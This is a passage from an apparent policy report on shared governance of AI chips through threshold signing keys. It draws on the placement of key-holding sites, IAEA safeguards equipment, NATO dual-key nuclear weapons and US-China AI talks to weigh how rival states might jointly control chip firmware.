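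A maker can also disrupt signing by accident. PTI, for example, had to abandon a new root key when support for its HSMs ended. The holders of a threshold key could avoid such a loss by resharing the key to another maker's devices.

### Counting powers instead of buildings

Suppose that an oversight body signs updates after its members have voted, and keeps the seven shares of a 5-of-7 key in seven countries:

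| Site | Who runs it | Where the device was made |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The oversight body | Germany |
| Geneva | An American security company | Switzerland |
| Singapore | Singapore's government | United States |
| Beijing | China's government | China |
| Vienna | The oversight body | Germany |
| Brasília | Brazil's government | France |
| Nairobi | Kenya's government | Switzerland |

The United States hosts only one of these sites, but it could stop three. It could close the one in Virginia, order the American company to leave Geneva, and forbid the manufacturer from supporting the device in Singapore. That would leave four shares, one too few to sign anything, so the United States would have a veto that no treaty gave it. The Virginia and Geneva sites could stop within a day, but the Singapore device would keep working until it needed a repair.

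If its members agreed on sanctions, the European Union could also block three shares, through its authority over Vienna as host and over the German and French devices in Virginia and Brasília. Neither power could sign alone, because signing takes five shares.

Replacing the American company in Geneva with Swiss staff would reduce the United States to two shares. Using a Swiss device in Brasília would reduce the European Union to two but raise Switzerland to three. With a Chinese device in Brasília, none of the four would have power over more than two shares. The United States and the European Union could still stop three shares by acting together, because these changes limit only what each power can do alone. The parties would have to recount the shares whenever a site changed its contractor or equipment, or a host joined an alliance.

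### Seven sites, each reachable 95% of the time

Sites also fail for ordinary reasons, such as storms, strikes and broken equipment. Suppose that each of the seven is reachable 95% of the time and that their failures are independent. The chance that at least five are reachable is the sum of three cases:

- All seven: 0.95⁷ = 69.83%
- Exactly six: 7 × 0.95⁶ × 0.05 = 25.73%
- Exactly five: 21 × 0.95⁵ × 0.05² = 4.06%

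The total is 99.62%, which leaves about 33 hours a year when the group cannot sign. If some sites always fail together, for example because they depend on the same government, the result is much worse:

| Situation | Chance that five sites are reachable | Time without a quorum each year |
|---|---|---|
| Seven independent sites | 99.62% | 33 hours |
| Two sites that always fail together | 98.76% | 4.5 days |
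| Three sites that always fail together | 94.95% | 18 days |
| Two sites lost for good | 77.38% | 83 days |
| Three sites lost for good | 0% | All year |

In the third row, the scheme is slightly less reliable than a single site. Whenever the shared cause stops those three sites, the whole scheme stops, so the parties have paid for seven sites without improving availability.

If two sites are lost for good, all five of the others must be reachable at once to sign. If each is reachable 95% of the time, all five are reachable only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). This may be tolerable for quarterly updates, because if outages last less than a day, signing attempts on three well-separated days would all fail only about 1% of the time. The bigger worry is that any one of the remaining hosts could then block every signature.

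The parties should therefore replace lost sites quickly, which could be hard if the legal work started only after the loss. Estonia and Luxembourg signed their first memorandum in November 2016 and planned to open the data centre more than a year later, in early 2018. The parties could sign agreements for two spare sites at the outset and leave the sites empty until needed.

Emergency signing needs higher availability because a delay of hours matters. If five duty offices were each available the same 95% of the time and any three could sign, there would be a quorum 99.88% of the time, leaving about ten hours a year without one.

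### Four plans for the sites

The cheapest plan is to keep every share in one headquarters. Officers would need to travel to only one place, and each could watch the others' devices. But the host state could stop all signing by closing the building, or get the whole key by breaking into the devices, so splitting the key would not protect against the host. A host state may also refuse people entry despite a headquarters agreement. In 1988 the United States refused Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, a visa to address the United Nations in New York, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva.

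With one site per party, each state keeps its key share in its own territory. This suits a scheme in which each share is a state's vote, because a state that closes its site is only refusing to sign, which it was already entitled to do. Foreign courts and police cannot reach the device, although its maker's government might. But the other parties have little control over what a state does with a device in its own territory, so they would want seals and cameras on it.

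Neutral hosts could hold shares on behalf of the oversight body. The parties would then have no power over the sites beyond their votes. But a host's neutrality can change faster than a treaty can. Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions on Russia within days of the 2022 invasion. Austria and Luxembourg are members of the Union. Small hosts may also find it hard to resist a large trading partner that wants a site closed.

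A mixture of home and neutral sites works best, and the right mixture depends on what the shares represent. If a few major approvers must all sign, each should have one device at home and another in a neutral country, under an agreement like Estonia's but without emergency entry. With three approvers and one site each, all three would be reachable only 85.7% of the time. A second, independent site for each would raise this to 99.3%. Each approver should use a different neutral host, so that no host could stop or seize more than one backup.

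If the shares belong to the oversight body, most of the sites should be in neutral countries on different continents, with at most one in any major power's territory. The body's headquarters would hold no share. The country hosting it could still delay meetings and keep inspectors out, but it could not stop a signature that the members had already approved.

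## Guarding equipment inside a state that may want to tamper with it

An agreement can forbid a host state from opening a signing device, but the other parties also need a way to find out whether it has done so. The IAEA has the same problem with its own equipment. To check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, it keeps cameras, seals and radiation sensors inside plants that those states control.

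In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that in mid-2025 the agency's equipment register listed about 55,600 items, which had cost over €259 million, at its headquarters and in 59 states. The agency also manages computers, laboratory instruments and software as safeguards assets, so seals and cameras are probably only part of that total. Separate counts for seals and cameras are older. The 2011 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* reports that the agency checked about 20,000 metal seals a year and that in 2010 its headquarters had remote links to 140 camera systems.

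### From supplier to nuclear plant

A typical instrument goes through these steps:

1. The IAEA buys it or receives it from a member state. The United States, for example, recently handed over a system that measures the uranium in storage cylinders. National authorities also supply some of the cameras that they share with the agency.
2. Engineers confirm that the design works safely and securely. The agency then authorises it for use, after its own staff or outside experts have looked for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.
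3. Technicians install it in the plant, with its sensor, electronics and cables inside enclosures that show signs of tampering.
4. The instrument signs each image or measurement, with a counter or the time so that nobody can pass off an old recording as new. It also encrypts data that the plant's operator should not see.
5. It sends the data to Vienna or a regional office over the internet or by satellite, or stores them for an inspector to collect.
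6. Inspectors compare the data with what the operator declared, and technicians replace equipment as it ages.

The order matters in step 4. If the data are signed after they leave the sealed enclosure, the plant's staff can change them first, and the altered version will carry a valid signature.

*Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (2009) is by Tolk, of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and Zendel, of the IAEA. They write that designers must assume the attacker is a state that knows everything about the system except its passwords and secret keys. It can get a copy to practise on, make exact counterfeits of the enclosure and exploit unpublished software flaws. A state hosting an HSM would have the same abilities. Tolk and Zendel add that, without adequate protection, the agency could not know whether anyone had ever tampered with its data.

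The IAEA can detect faults in its electronic instruments early. According to its 2011 handbook, a system in Vienna collects the instruments' battery levels, temperatures and tamper warnings every night, and technicians review this data daily, though sometimes up to three working days late. In the year to June 2025, the agency's digital instruments and electronic seals failed less than once per thousand uses. That figure measures only reliability, so a camera that someone had skilfully altered would count as working.

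### How seals work and how they fail

The traditional IAEA seal is a metal cap that encloses the ends of a wire looped through a container's fastening. Staff photograph the random scratches and solder smears inside each cap. An inspector later removes the seal and takes it to Vienna, where staff compare it with the photographs. A newer type that inspectors can check on the spot is gradually replacing it.

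An electronic seal checks itself for tampering. The model that the IAEA describes in most detail sends a pulse of light round a loop of optical fibre about every 125 milliseconds and records each opening and closing. Fine wire foil lines the inside of its housing to detect drilling. If someone opens the housing, the seal deletes the keys that it uses to authenticate and encrypt its data, so the intruder cannot use it to send false reports. A separate emergency battery, which lasts about ten years, powers the deletion even if the main batteries are dead. The agency has begun to replace this model too, and by mid-2025 it had deployed the successor at eight facilities in four states.

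A seal protects only the place where it is attached, so someone could cut through the container's wall and weld it up again without disturbing the seal. Inspectors therefore have to examine the whole container. In 2024 they used a laser system in Canada that maps the surfaces of spent-fuel casks to reveal such repairs. Comparing seals by eye is slow and prone to error, and a seal that does not report remotely gives no warning until somebody looks at it.

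Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, tested hundreds of types of commercial seals and could defeat them quickly with simple tools. He argued that inspectors detect tampering much better when they know which signs to look for. The IAEA has an independent body test its seals for weaknesses, but those tests would not include an attack that a state had kept secret.

### One camera for two inspectorates

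Both the IAEA and a regional agency inspect some nuclear plants. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, inspects civil nuclear material in the Union. ABACC, a joint agency that Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991, sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. Separate cameras for each agency would cost more, take up space and expose more technicians to radiation, so the IAEA can agree to share equipment with the regional agency.

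The usual rules for shared equipment favour the IAEA. According to Tolk and Zendel, the head of its safeguards department must approve each arrangement with a partner, and experts must analyse the equipment's weaknesses under joint use, in addition to the normal tests. The equipment is kept under IAEA or common seals, and the partner cannot open it unless the IAEA is present. Only the IAEA may approve and install software updates. Unless its Director General directs otherwise, the agency must treat the partner as a potential adversary.

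These rules help the IAEA confirm that its partner has not altered the equipment. The partner has less protection against the IAEA. It can attend when the agency opens the equipment, check a common seal and take part in testing, but it cannot refuse an update. Euratom and ABACC can accept this because the IAEA is a neutral body with no plants of its own in their territory. Two rival states sharing a monitoring device would each want the stronger protection that the IAEA has.

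The kind of cryptography also matters. If the camera authenticates its images with a secret key that both bodies share, either body can forge an image and blame the camera. A key pair avoids this, because the two bodies need only the public key. The IAEA's handbook credits public-key cryptography, together with built-in sealing, with making its newer cameras easy to share without extra security measures. Two rival blocs could divide the keys for such a camera as follows:

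| Key | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's private signing key | Only the camera, which generates it | Signing images |
| Camera's public key | Both blocs | Checking images, but not forging them |
| Private decryption keys | One for each bloc | Reading that bloc's encrypted copy |
| Firmware signing keys | One for each bloc, with both signatures required | Changing what the camera does |

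Whoever controls the camera's firmware could make it replay footage of an empty room and sign that footage as genuine, so rival blocs would have to control the camera's updates as carefully as the chips' own.

The IAEA generally does not give individual states detailed data from its instruments, because an operator who knew the instruments' exact errors could adjust its declarations to hide small thefts. An automated system introduced in 2009 releases the agreed data only after the operator or national authority has submitted its declaration. A signing site would have less need for this delay because there is nothing to measure, and all the parties could receive the same footage at once.

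### What a seal cannot stop

IAEA seals detect tampering but do not prevent it. The agency's 2011 handbook states that they are not designed to provide any physical protection, and anyone with a pair of bolt cutters can open a sealed container. The seals are meant to ensure that the agency finds out, so that governments can respond before the material becomes a weapon.

Detection is useful because nuclear material takes time to turn into a bomb. In its 2022 glossary, the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to make metal bomb components from different materials, assuming that it had already built and tested the necessary facilities. The traditional goals for detecting a diversion follow roughly the same order:

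| Starting material | Time to make bomb components | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Pure compounds of either | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Either material in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

For the first two materials, an alarm can meet the goal even if it comes after the state has finished the components, though the state would still have to assemble the weapon. Inspectors also need access to meet the goals. At the end of July 2025, the IAEA (2026) reminded Iran of the agency's timeliness goal while pressing for inspections to resume after military attacks on nuclear sites.

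A stolen signing key can be used without any such delay. An elliptic-curve private key is 32 bytes long, and a thief who has copied it can sign a valid update within a second. The theft is also harder to confirm than a theft of nuclear material. When a seal is broken, IAEA inspectors can measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. Copying a key leaves the original in the device, so inspecting the device can't prove that no copy exists. The parties would have to treat any unexplained opening of the device as a theft.

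Threshold signing can restore some of the warning time. If the holders of a 5-of-7 key reshare it every quarter and destroy the old shares, a thief has to obtain five shares within the same quarter, because shares from different quarters do not work together. The time needed to reach five sites then provides warning, as processing time does for uranium. If each approver instead has its own complete key, stealing one gives the thief a whole vote at once.

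### A sealed signing device in a host state

Suppose the oversight body keeps a key share in an HSM in a neutral state, and two rival blocs want evidence that nobody has tampered with it. Protection should start before the device contains any secret. The body could deliver ten identical HSMs and let each bloc choose one at random to take home and dismantle. An inspector would then draw one of the other eight for use. If someone had altered one HSM, there would be a one in ten chance of it going into service. If someone had altered five, the blocs would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of them.

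Each bloc would then attach its own seal to the device's enclosure, one passive and one electronic, so that an intruder would need different skills to defeat each. If each seal missed an intrusion 10% of the time and the failures were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. The failures would not be independent if the intruder cut through the back of the enclosure, which neither seal covers. Cameras could monitor the enclosure from outside, and the IAEA already uses laser curtains, which detect anyone entering a defined area, at five storage facilities in four states.

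Inspectors can check a random sample of thousands of containers, but they may have to check every device when there are only a handful. The IAEA's formula for the number of items to check is *n* = *N* × (1 − β^(1/*D*)), rounded up, where *N* is the number of items, *D* is the number a cheat would have to falsify, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all the falsified items. With 1,000 containers, ten of them falsified, and a 5% chance of missing all ten, inspectors need to check 259. With seven HSMs, one of them altered, and the same 5% chance, the formula gives 6.65, so they have to check all seven.

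The parties could therefore visit every site but keep the dates secret. However, surprise visits can be slow to reveal tampering. If there is a one-in-thirty chance of a visit each day, a broken seal has a 36% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days. An electronic seal that reports every hour would cut the delay to hours if the parties treated a missed report as an alarm. A network fault would look the same as an attack at first, so each site would need a second connection and inspectors who could arrive the next day.

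Inspectors should also periodically take devices away and dismantle them, much as IAEA inspectors take metal seals to Vienna for examination. An HSM with a live key share is too dangerous to ship, so the holders would first move the share to a replacement and erase the old device's secrets. They would keep its logs, because a record of unexplained signatures may be the best evidence of misuse.

Self-erasure is the only one of these measures that can keep the secrets from a thief. Like the electronic seal, an HSM can delete its secrets when it detects drilling, opening or a failing battery. A host state that seized the whole device, as North Korea and Iran removed IAEA equipment, would then probably find no secrets in it. The state could also trigger the erasure on purpose, but it could already stop the device from signing by closing the building. Accidental erasures would be a bigger nuisance,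 since the holders would have to replace each lost share.

None of these measures helps against an attacker who never opens the enclosure. Tolk and Zendel warn that a state can use an instrument's electromagnetic emissions to learn, for example, when the instrument is taking a measurement. A poorly designed HSM's emissions could reveal parts of the key while it signs, even if every seal is intact. The parties could reduce the risk by putting the device in a shielded room, using it rarely and choosing a design that performs each calculation in a way that hides the key. They would also need to test the room themselves, since the host state's contractors would probably have built it.

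## What NATO's dual-key nuclear weapons show about two-state control

Seals and cameras can reveal that a host state has tampered with a device, but they can't stop it from acting alone. During the Cold War, Britain and the United States arranged some nuclear weapons so that neither government was supposed to be able to fire them without the other. This arrangement, known as a dual key, is the best-known case of two states sharing physical control of a machine.

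Discussions of such weapons often run together four different things:

- Possession is physical custody of the weapon.
- The ability to disable is the power to keep the weapon from working.
- The authority to release is the right, under a law or an agreement, to decide that the armed forces may use it.
- The ability to use alone is the practical power to fire it, whatever anyone else has decided.

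### The two keys on Thor

In February 1958 the American and British governments agreed to station Thor missiles in England, where Royal Air Force (RAF) crews would operate them. Thor was an American missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) describes the arrangement using declassified files and the recollections of RAF officers. British ministers, under pressure over American bases, had asked for a clause that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control". The resulting arrangement required a joint decision on every launch and a second key.

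The warheads stayed American because a US law, the McMahon Act, restricted the sharing of nuclear weapons, according to the Harrington Museum's *Thor in the United Kingdom*. The Federation of American Scientists reports that at Feltwell, the first base to become operational, an American detachment kept custody of the warheads, maintained them and received the US orders to release them.

Launch orders travelled through two separate channels. The American order went from Strategic Air Command through an American air division to the squadron, and the British order went from the Air Ministry through Bomber Command. The launch then took about 15 minutes:

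1. The crew checked the equipment and the targeting data and began the countdown.
2. They drew back the missile's shelter, raised the missile and entered the targeting data.
3. They loaded the fuel.
4. They switched the missile to its own power supply.
5. The officers received authenticated launch codes and turned their keys, and the engine started.

An RAF officer had to turn one key to launch the missile, and an American officer had to turn another to arm the warhead. With only the British key, the missile would have carried an unarmed warhead.

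Possession was less clear than this division suggests. The original plan was to store the warheads separately and fit them in a crisis. Fitting them would have taken 24 hours if they were at the main bases and 57 if they were all at Lakenheath. British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack, so in May 1960 it was decided to keep the warheads on the missiles. A memo to the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, questioned how a warhead on another country's missile could be in exclusive American custody when "the only real control is possession of one of the firing keys". By that reasoning, the memo added, the ally with the other key could also claim exclusive custody.

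In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed a Thor missile by leaning on the American keyway. Staff from the US Air Force and Douglas, the missile's maker, then fixed the flaw on every missile. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", though Twigge and Scott think the aim was to find faults, not to exploit them. They say it is "perhaps not impossible" that British crews could have armed their missiles on their own in a crisis. They think it virtually inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in each launch.

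The keys controlled only the final step. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the American authorities, though the American air division in Britain would have known. By then British ministers had decided to retire Thor, and the last missiles left their stations in August 1963. Other British dual-key weapons lasted longer. According to the Oxford Research Group, all three British services deployed American weapons under dual-key control during the Cold War, including bombs, depth charges and artillery.

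### A lock inside the weapon

Thor's dual key depended on an American officer being there to guard a key. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock built into the weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy decided to buy PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would deliver them (White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962)). The US National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) made this an urgent programme in March 1963.

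Congress had been worried about weapons mounted on allied aircraft. Its atomic energy committee had asked whether the United States had legally "lost possession" of them, according to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reproduces notes on declassified documents. A PAL makes that legal question less important, though it does not settle it, because allied troops who overpowered the American guards would have a bomb they could not readily arm. After 1991 Ukraine was in a similar position, with Soviet warheads on its territory but no control over the codes.

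The United States keeps the codes for its permissive action links (PALs). An allied crew cannot unlock a weapon without a release order from the President, which passes down an American chain of command. A PAL therefore gives one country a veto, which makes it closer to a chip licence issued by a single government than to a jointly held governance key.

### American bombs on allied aircraft

The United States keeps B61 gravity bombs at air bases in Europe, and some allies provide aircraft and crews that could drop them. PIR Center's *Russia US Nuclear Nonproliferation Dialogue* (2025) traces this arrangement to agreements in the 1950s with the Netherlands, Italy, West Germany and others, which kept the weapons in American custody but made them available to allied forces. NATO (2026) says the United States has "absolute control and custody" of the bombs.

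The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states with nuclear weapons from transferring them, or control over them, to anyone else. NATO argues that its nuclear sharing is consistent with the treaty because the negotiators took the existing arrangements into account. In the 1960s American officials also argued that the treaty would no longer apply once a decision had been made to go to war, which is when an allied aircraft would take off with an American bomb. Russia and many states without nuclear weapons reject this interpretation.

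NATO also says that its members keep political control of all aspects of its nuclear deterrence. They do this by setting policy and consulting through its Nuclear Planning Group, but that does not give each member a key. A host government could stop a mission that relied on its own aircraft and pilots by grounding them, but it could not unlock the bombs or prevent the United States from using other weapons from elsewhere.

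Britain is preparing to rejoin this system. The RAF retired its last air-dropped nuclear bomb in 1998, and the United States removed its own bombs from Lakenheath between 2004 and 2008. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters, which can carry the B61-12, and join NATO's nuclear mission. The 2026 Defence Investment Plan confirmed the nuclear role, according to Libertad Digital's *El Reino Unido comprará cazas F35A, certificados para lanzar bombas nucleares* (2026). The aircraft and crews will be British, but the weapons will remain under American control (El Español's *Reino Unido recupera el 'brazo nuclear' de la RAF* (2026)). Britain will still have its own warheads on Trident submarines, which it can use without American agreement.

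The new role is still some way off. In July 2026 Air Vice-Marshal Jim Beck said that the RAF had bought the F-35As for its training unit and that the nuclear role was a separate function (45eNord.ca's *Le Royaume-Uni « n'a pas acheté » de F-35A pour un rôle nucléaire* (2026)). That month Britain was still working out how many aircraft and how much refuelling the mission would need, according to Aviation Week's *UK Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* (2026).

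American forces in Britain are preparing too. The Federation of American Scientists' *NATO Nuclear Posture Moving North* (2026) uses satellite images to show a new security perimeter being built at Lakenheath around 22 aircraft shelters with underground bomb vaults. The shelters are for American aircraft, and it is unclear whether any bombs have arrived.

### Cruise missiles without a second key

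In December 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe in response to the Soviet SS-20. Britain agreed to take 160 cruise missiles, which launch vehicles could carry away from their bases in a crisis. Defence Secretary Michael Heseltine told Parliament in February 1983 that a dual key had been on offer (*Cruise missiles*, in Hansard, the official record of debates). His deputy, Peter Blaker, confirmed that the government had "considered and rejected" it in 1979 (Hansard (1983)).

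Ministers relied instead on a January 1952 communiqué, which said that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be "a matter for joint decision". A secret 1958 agreement, known as Murphy-Dean after its two negotiators, set out the procedures. The British routinely asked to renew the understanding when either country changed its leader, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

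Critics wanted a device that would work even if the promise failed. William Rodgers, a Social Democrat and former Labour defence spokesman, defined a dual key as a system in which both leaders made explicit decisions, and each country sent its decision separately for its own personnel to carry out in the firing system (Hansard (1983)). In the same debate, the Liberal David Penhaligon said that without a dual key, a maverick President could fire the missiles whatever Britain did, and he wanted the Prime Minister to have "a physical 'No'". Some Conservatives agreed, including Alan Clark, who argued that an understanding designed for slow bombers did not suit missiles that could leave their bases and be fired electronically.

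Another argument for a key was that it would reassure the public. David Owen, a former Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that Thor's dual key had won the confidence of all parties (Hansard). He overstated its support. Twigge and Scott describe anti-nuclear protests against Thor and opposition from the Labour Party, partly because Labour thought the missile was useful only for a first strike.

Heseltine's main public objection was the price. He said that Britain would have to own the missiles to have a dual key, and that 160 of them would cost about £1 billion over ten years. Rodgers denied that Britain would have to buy them. The earlier Thor arrangement weakens Heseltine's argument because the United States had paid all the dollar costs and Britain had set aside only £10 million to build the sites, a small fraction of £1 billion even after inflation.

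In private, ministers worried more about the alliance. The UK Cabinet's *Basing of United States Cruise Missiles* (1983) contains the minutes of a meeting that Margaret Thatcher chaired on 8 March. According to these minutes, the discussion covered several dangers:

- A dual-key missile would deter the Soviet Union less, because the missiles were supposed to tie America's nuclear forces to Europe's defence.
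- Asking for a key would suggest that Britain wanted to restrain the United States, which might damage cooperation on Trident.
- Italy would ask for one too. West Germany, whose politics ruled out even an indirect share in controlling such missiles, might then withdraw its support for the whole deployment.

Ministers also doubted that a British key would add much. It could stop launches from British soil, but a President who expected Britain to refuse could still wage nuclear war with the many other weapons under sole American control.

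One substitute they considered was to send the Prime Minister's consent separately through British channels, so that an order to fire would not be valid until the base had received that consent. This procedural dual key would have depended on American officers following the procedure. Heseltine also proposed doubling the RAF guard force, which would have made up to two-thirds of the guards British.

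The hardest issue was moving the missiles off their bases. American officials wanted NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American, to be able to disperse them without political approval if their survival was at stake. According to the UK Cabinet's *Nuclear Defence Policy* (1983), ministers accepted this on 28 March but wanted the agreement to state that the Prime Minister had used her right of decision to grant this power in advance. Heseltine also suggested that the RAF officer accompanying the missiles report any dispersal at once, so that the government could try to have the order changed. He did not intend to tell the Americans about these instructions.

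In May Thatcher told Parliament that the understandings covered cruise missiles on or off their bases (Hansard (1983)). By July the government was promising that nobody would launch them without the Prime Minister's agreement (NZPA-Reuter's *'Dual key' for U.K. cruises*). The missiles arrived that November and were all gone by 1991 under a US-Soviet treaty. No President ever sought to fire them, so the promise, like Thor's keys, was never tested in practice.

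Ministers and their critics were both right, because they meant different kinds of control. Britain shared the authority to release the missiles, as ministers said, but the United States was able to use them alone.

| Arrangement | Possession | Who can disable it | Authority to release | Who could use it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor | The RAF had the missile, and American officers had custody of the warhead on it | Either state, by withholding its key | Both governments | Nobody by design, though British crews might have found a way |
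| Shared B61 bomb | The United States | The United States, by withholding the code; the host can only ground its own aircraft | The US President, after any consultation in NATO | The United States, with its own aircraft |
| Cruise missiles in Britain | The United States | The United States; Britain could only obstruct them on the ground | Both governments, by political understanding | The United States |
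| AI chip whose rule changes need two states' signatures | The chip's owner | Either state, by refusing to renew rules that expire | Both states | Nobody, unless the owner breaks the chip |

### What carries over to AI chips

Thor is evidence that two states can each hold a working veto over the other for years. Its separate order channels are worth copying because neither state had to rely on the other to pass on its decision. In a chip agreement, each approver could likewise receive and check a proposed update itself.

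But much of Thor's success depended on the alliance. When the RAF officer armed a missile by accident, the fault became known and American engineers fixed it. A rival that found such a flaw in a governed chip would have good reason to hide and exploit it. Britain and the United States were also committed to defending each other, so neither feared that the other would secretly prepare to use the missiles against it.

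The United States had also built the weapon. Britain depended on American engineers to repair the keyway and had to trust that they had put nothing else in the system. A state that governs chips made in its partner's country would be in Britain's position unless it could inspect the firmware and test the hardware itself.

The biggest difference between dual-key weapons and shared custody of chip keys is how often the parties must cooperate. Dual keys control the use of weapons that both governments hope never to use, and NATO still calls the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons "extremely remote". While Thor missiles were in service, from June 1959 to August 1963, the keys could go unused without anything ceasing to work. Over the same 50 months, a chip agreement with quarterly updates would need 16 rounds of joint signatures. With three-day licences, it would need about 500.

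Withholding a Thor key kept the missile on the ground and did not disrupt normal activity, but a state's refusal to renew a chip's rules stops normal work unless the parties have agreed on an extension or a baseline of permitted uses. Every renewal would therefore be an opportunity to bargain. Britain could not have used its key to extract trade concessions in peacetime, because Washington did not need a launch.

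The precedent therefore fits best when joint approval covers only exceptional acts. Chips could run ordinary work without permission and require both states' signatures only for a training run above an agreed size, much like the multiparty control that Belfield describes. If either state refused, that run would stop, but hospitals, banks and existing AI services would be unaffected. Even this arrangement would be harder to manage than Thor, because companies would want to start such runs several times a year and would lose money on every delay.

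Thor divided control between two states, but it relied on switches that a careless officer could defeat. PALs protect weapons in another state's hands with a lock inside the weapon, but only one state holds the codes. A chip agreement would need a lock inside the chip that opens only with both states' approval. That lock would have to be much more resistant to tampering than a PAL, because a thief with a stolen bomb would have to work while American forces tried to recover it, whereas a chip's owner can study thousands of identical chips at leisure in its own data centres.

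The cruise missile dispute is closer to the choice between enforced rules and checked promises. Britain chose a promise, although Heseltine also wanted a discreet way to learn at once if the missiles moved. A promise made sense between allies partly because asking for a key would have damaged their trust in each other. Rival states have less trust to lose by asking, and much more reason to want the key. The ministers' other objection would still apply, because a veto over governed chips does not stop a state that has enough ungoverned ones.

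## Could the United States and China hold keys together?

Britain and the United States were allies when they shared control of the Thor missiles. The United States and China are rivals, but an agreement on AI chips would do little without both of them. American companies design most of the world's leading AI chips and Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, so an agreement that only one of the two governments signed would leave out a large group of chips.

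### What each side would gain and fear

Washington would gain a limit on Chinese training runs that did not depend on catching smugglers. Export controls cover only the chips that American companies and their allies sell, whereas a jointly signed rule could also cover Huawei's. Beijing would gain a veto over the largest American training runs, which it cannot influence today. It might also be able to buy better chips, because Washington would have less reason to withhold chips that blocked forbidden work.

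Washington would mainly fear losing its lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who runs the AI talks with China, said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). With a shared key, Beijing could slow those laboratories by refusing to sign. Washington would also have to trust that Chinese-made chips contained the lock.

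China would fear that the United States could switch off chips in Chinese data centres. It would also fear a limit that froze both countries at today's level, because that would keep the United States ahead. Aarne and Petrie's model of defection implies that the country that is ahead has less reason to join.

### The H20 dispute

Nvidia designed the H20 for China, cutting its performance to comply with the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration began to require a licence for it. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted.

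On 31 July, about two weeks later, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called backdoor risks in the H20 and to submit documents. Beijing was now using American proposals to govern chips as evidence against buying them. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

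Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers, and cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the American government promoted in 1993. Two agencies each kept half of every Clipper chip's key, so that neither could listen in alone. Both agencies were American, so the arrangement did not reassure foreign buyers. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access.

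Nobody has published evidence of a backdoor in the H20. The Chinese regulator also had other motives, since the accusation helped domestic chipmakers and gave Beijing leverage in trade talks. But Nvidia could not have disproved the charge with documents alone. It alone signs the firmware, so even an H20 without a backdoor could receive a shutdown function in its next update. Requiring a second signature from a Chinese authority that had rebuilt the firmware would address that worry.

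Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in November 2025 Reuters reported that they had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. The following month President Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200. A year later it was still the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy, and Bessent described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", though as a minister defending export controls he had an incentive to think so.

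As China moves to its own chips, a Chinese signature on Nvidia's firmware would protect a shrinking share of China's computing. An agreement would also have to put an American public key into Huawei's chips, and Huawei's customers would then have the same fear about them that Beijing had about the H20. The bargaining might be fairer because each government would be asking the other to accept a foreign key, but each would also face opposition to the deal from its own industry.

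### The talks up to December 2026

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risks in Geneva on 14 May 2024, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of American administration (Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*).

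Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, set up the new dialogue and held a first session during consultations on 20–23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. On 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, the White House announced the dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), includes both. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. By mid-November neither government had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

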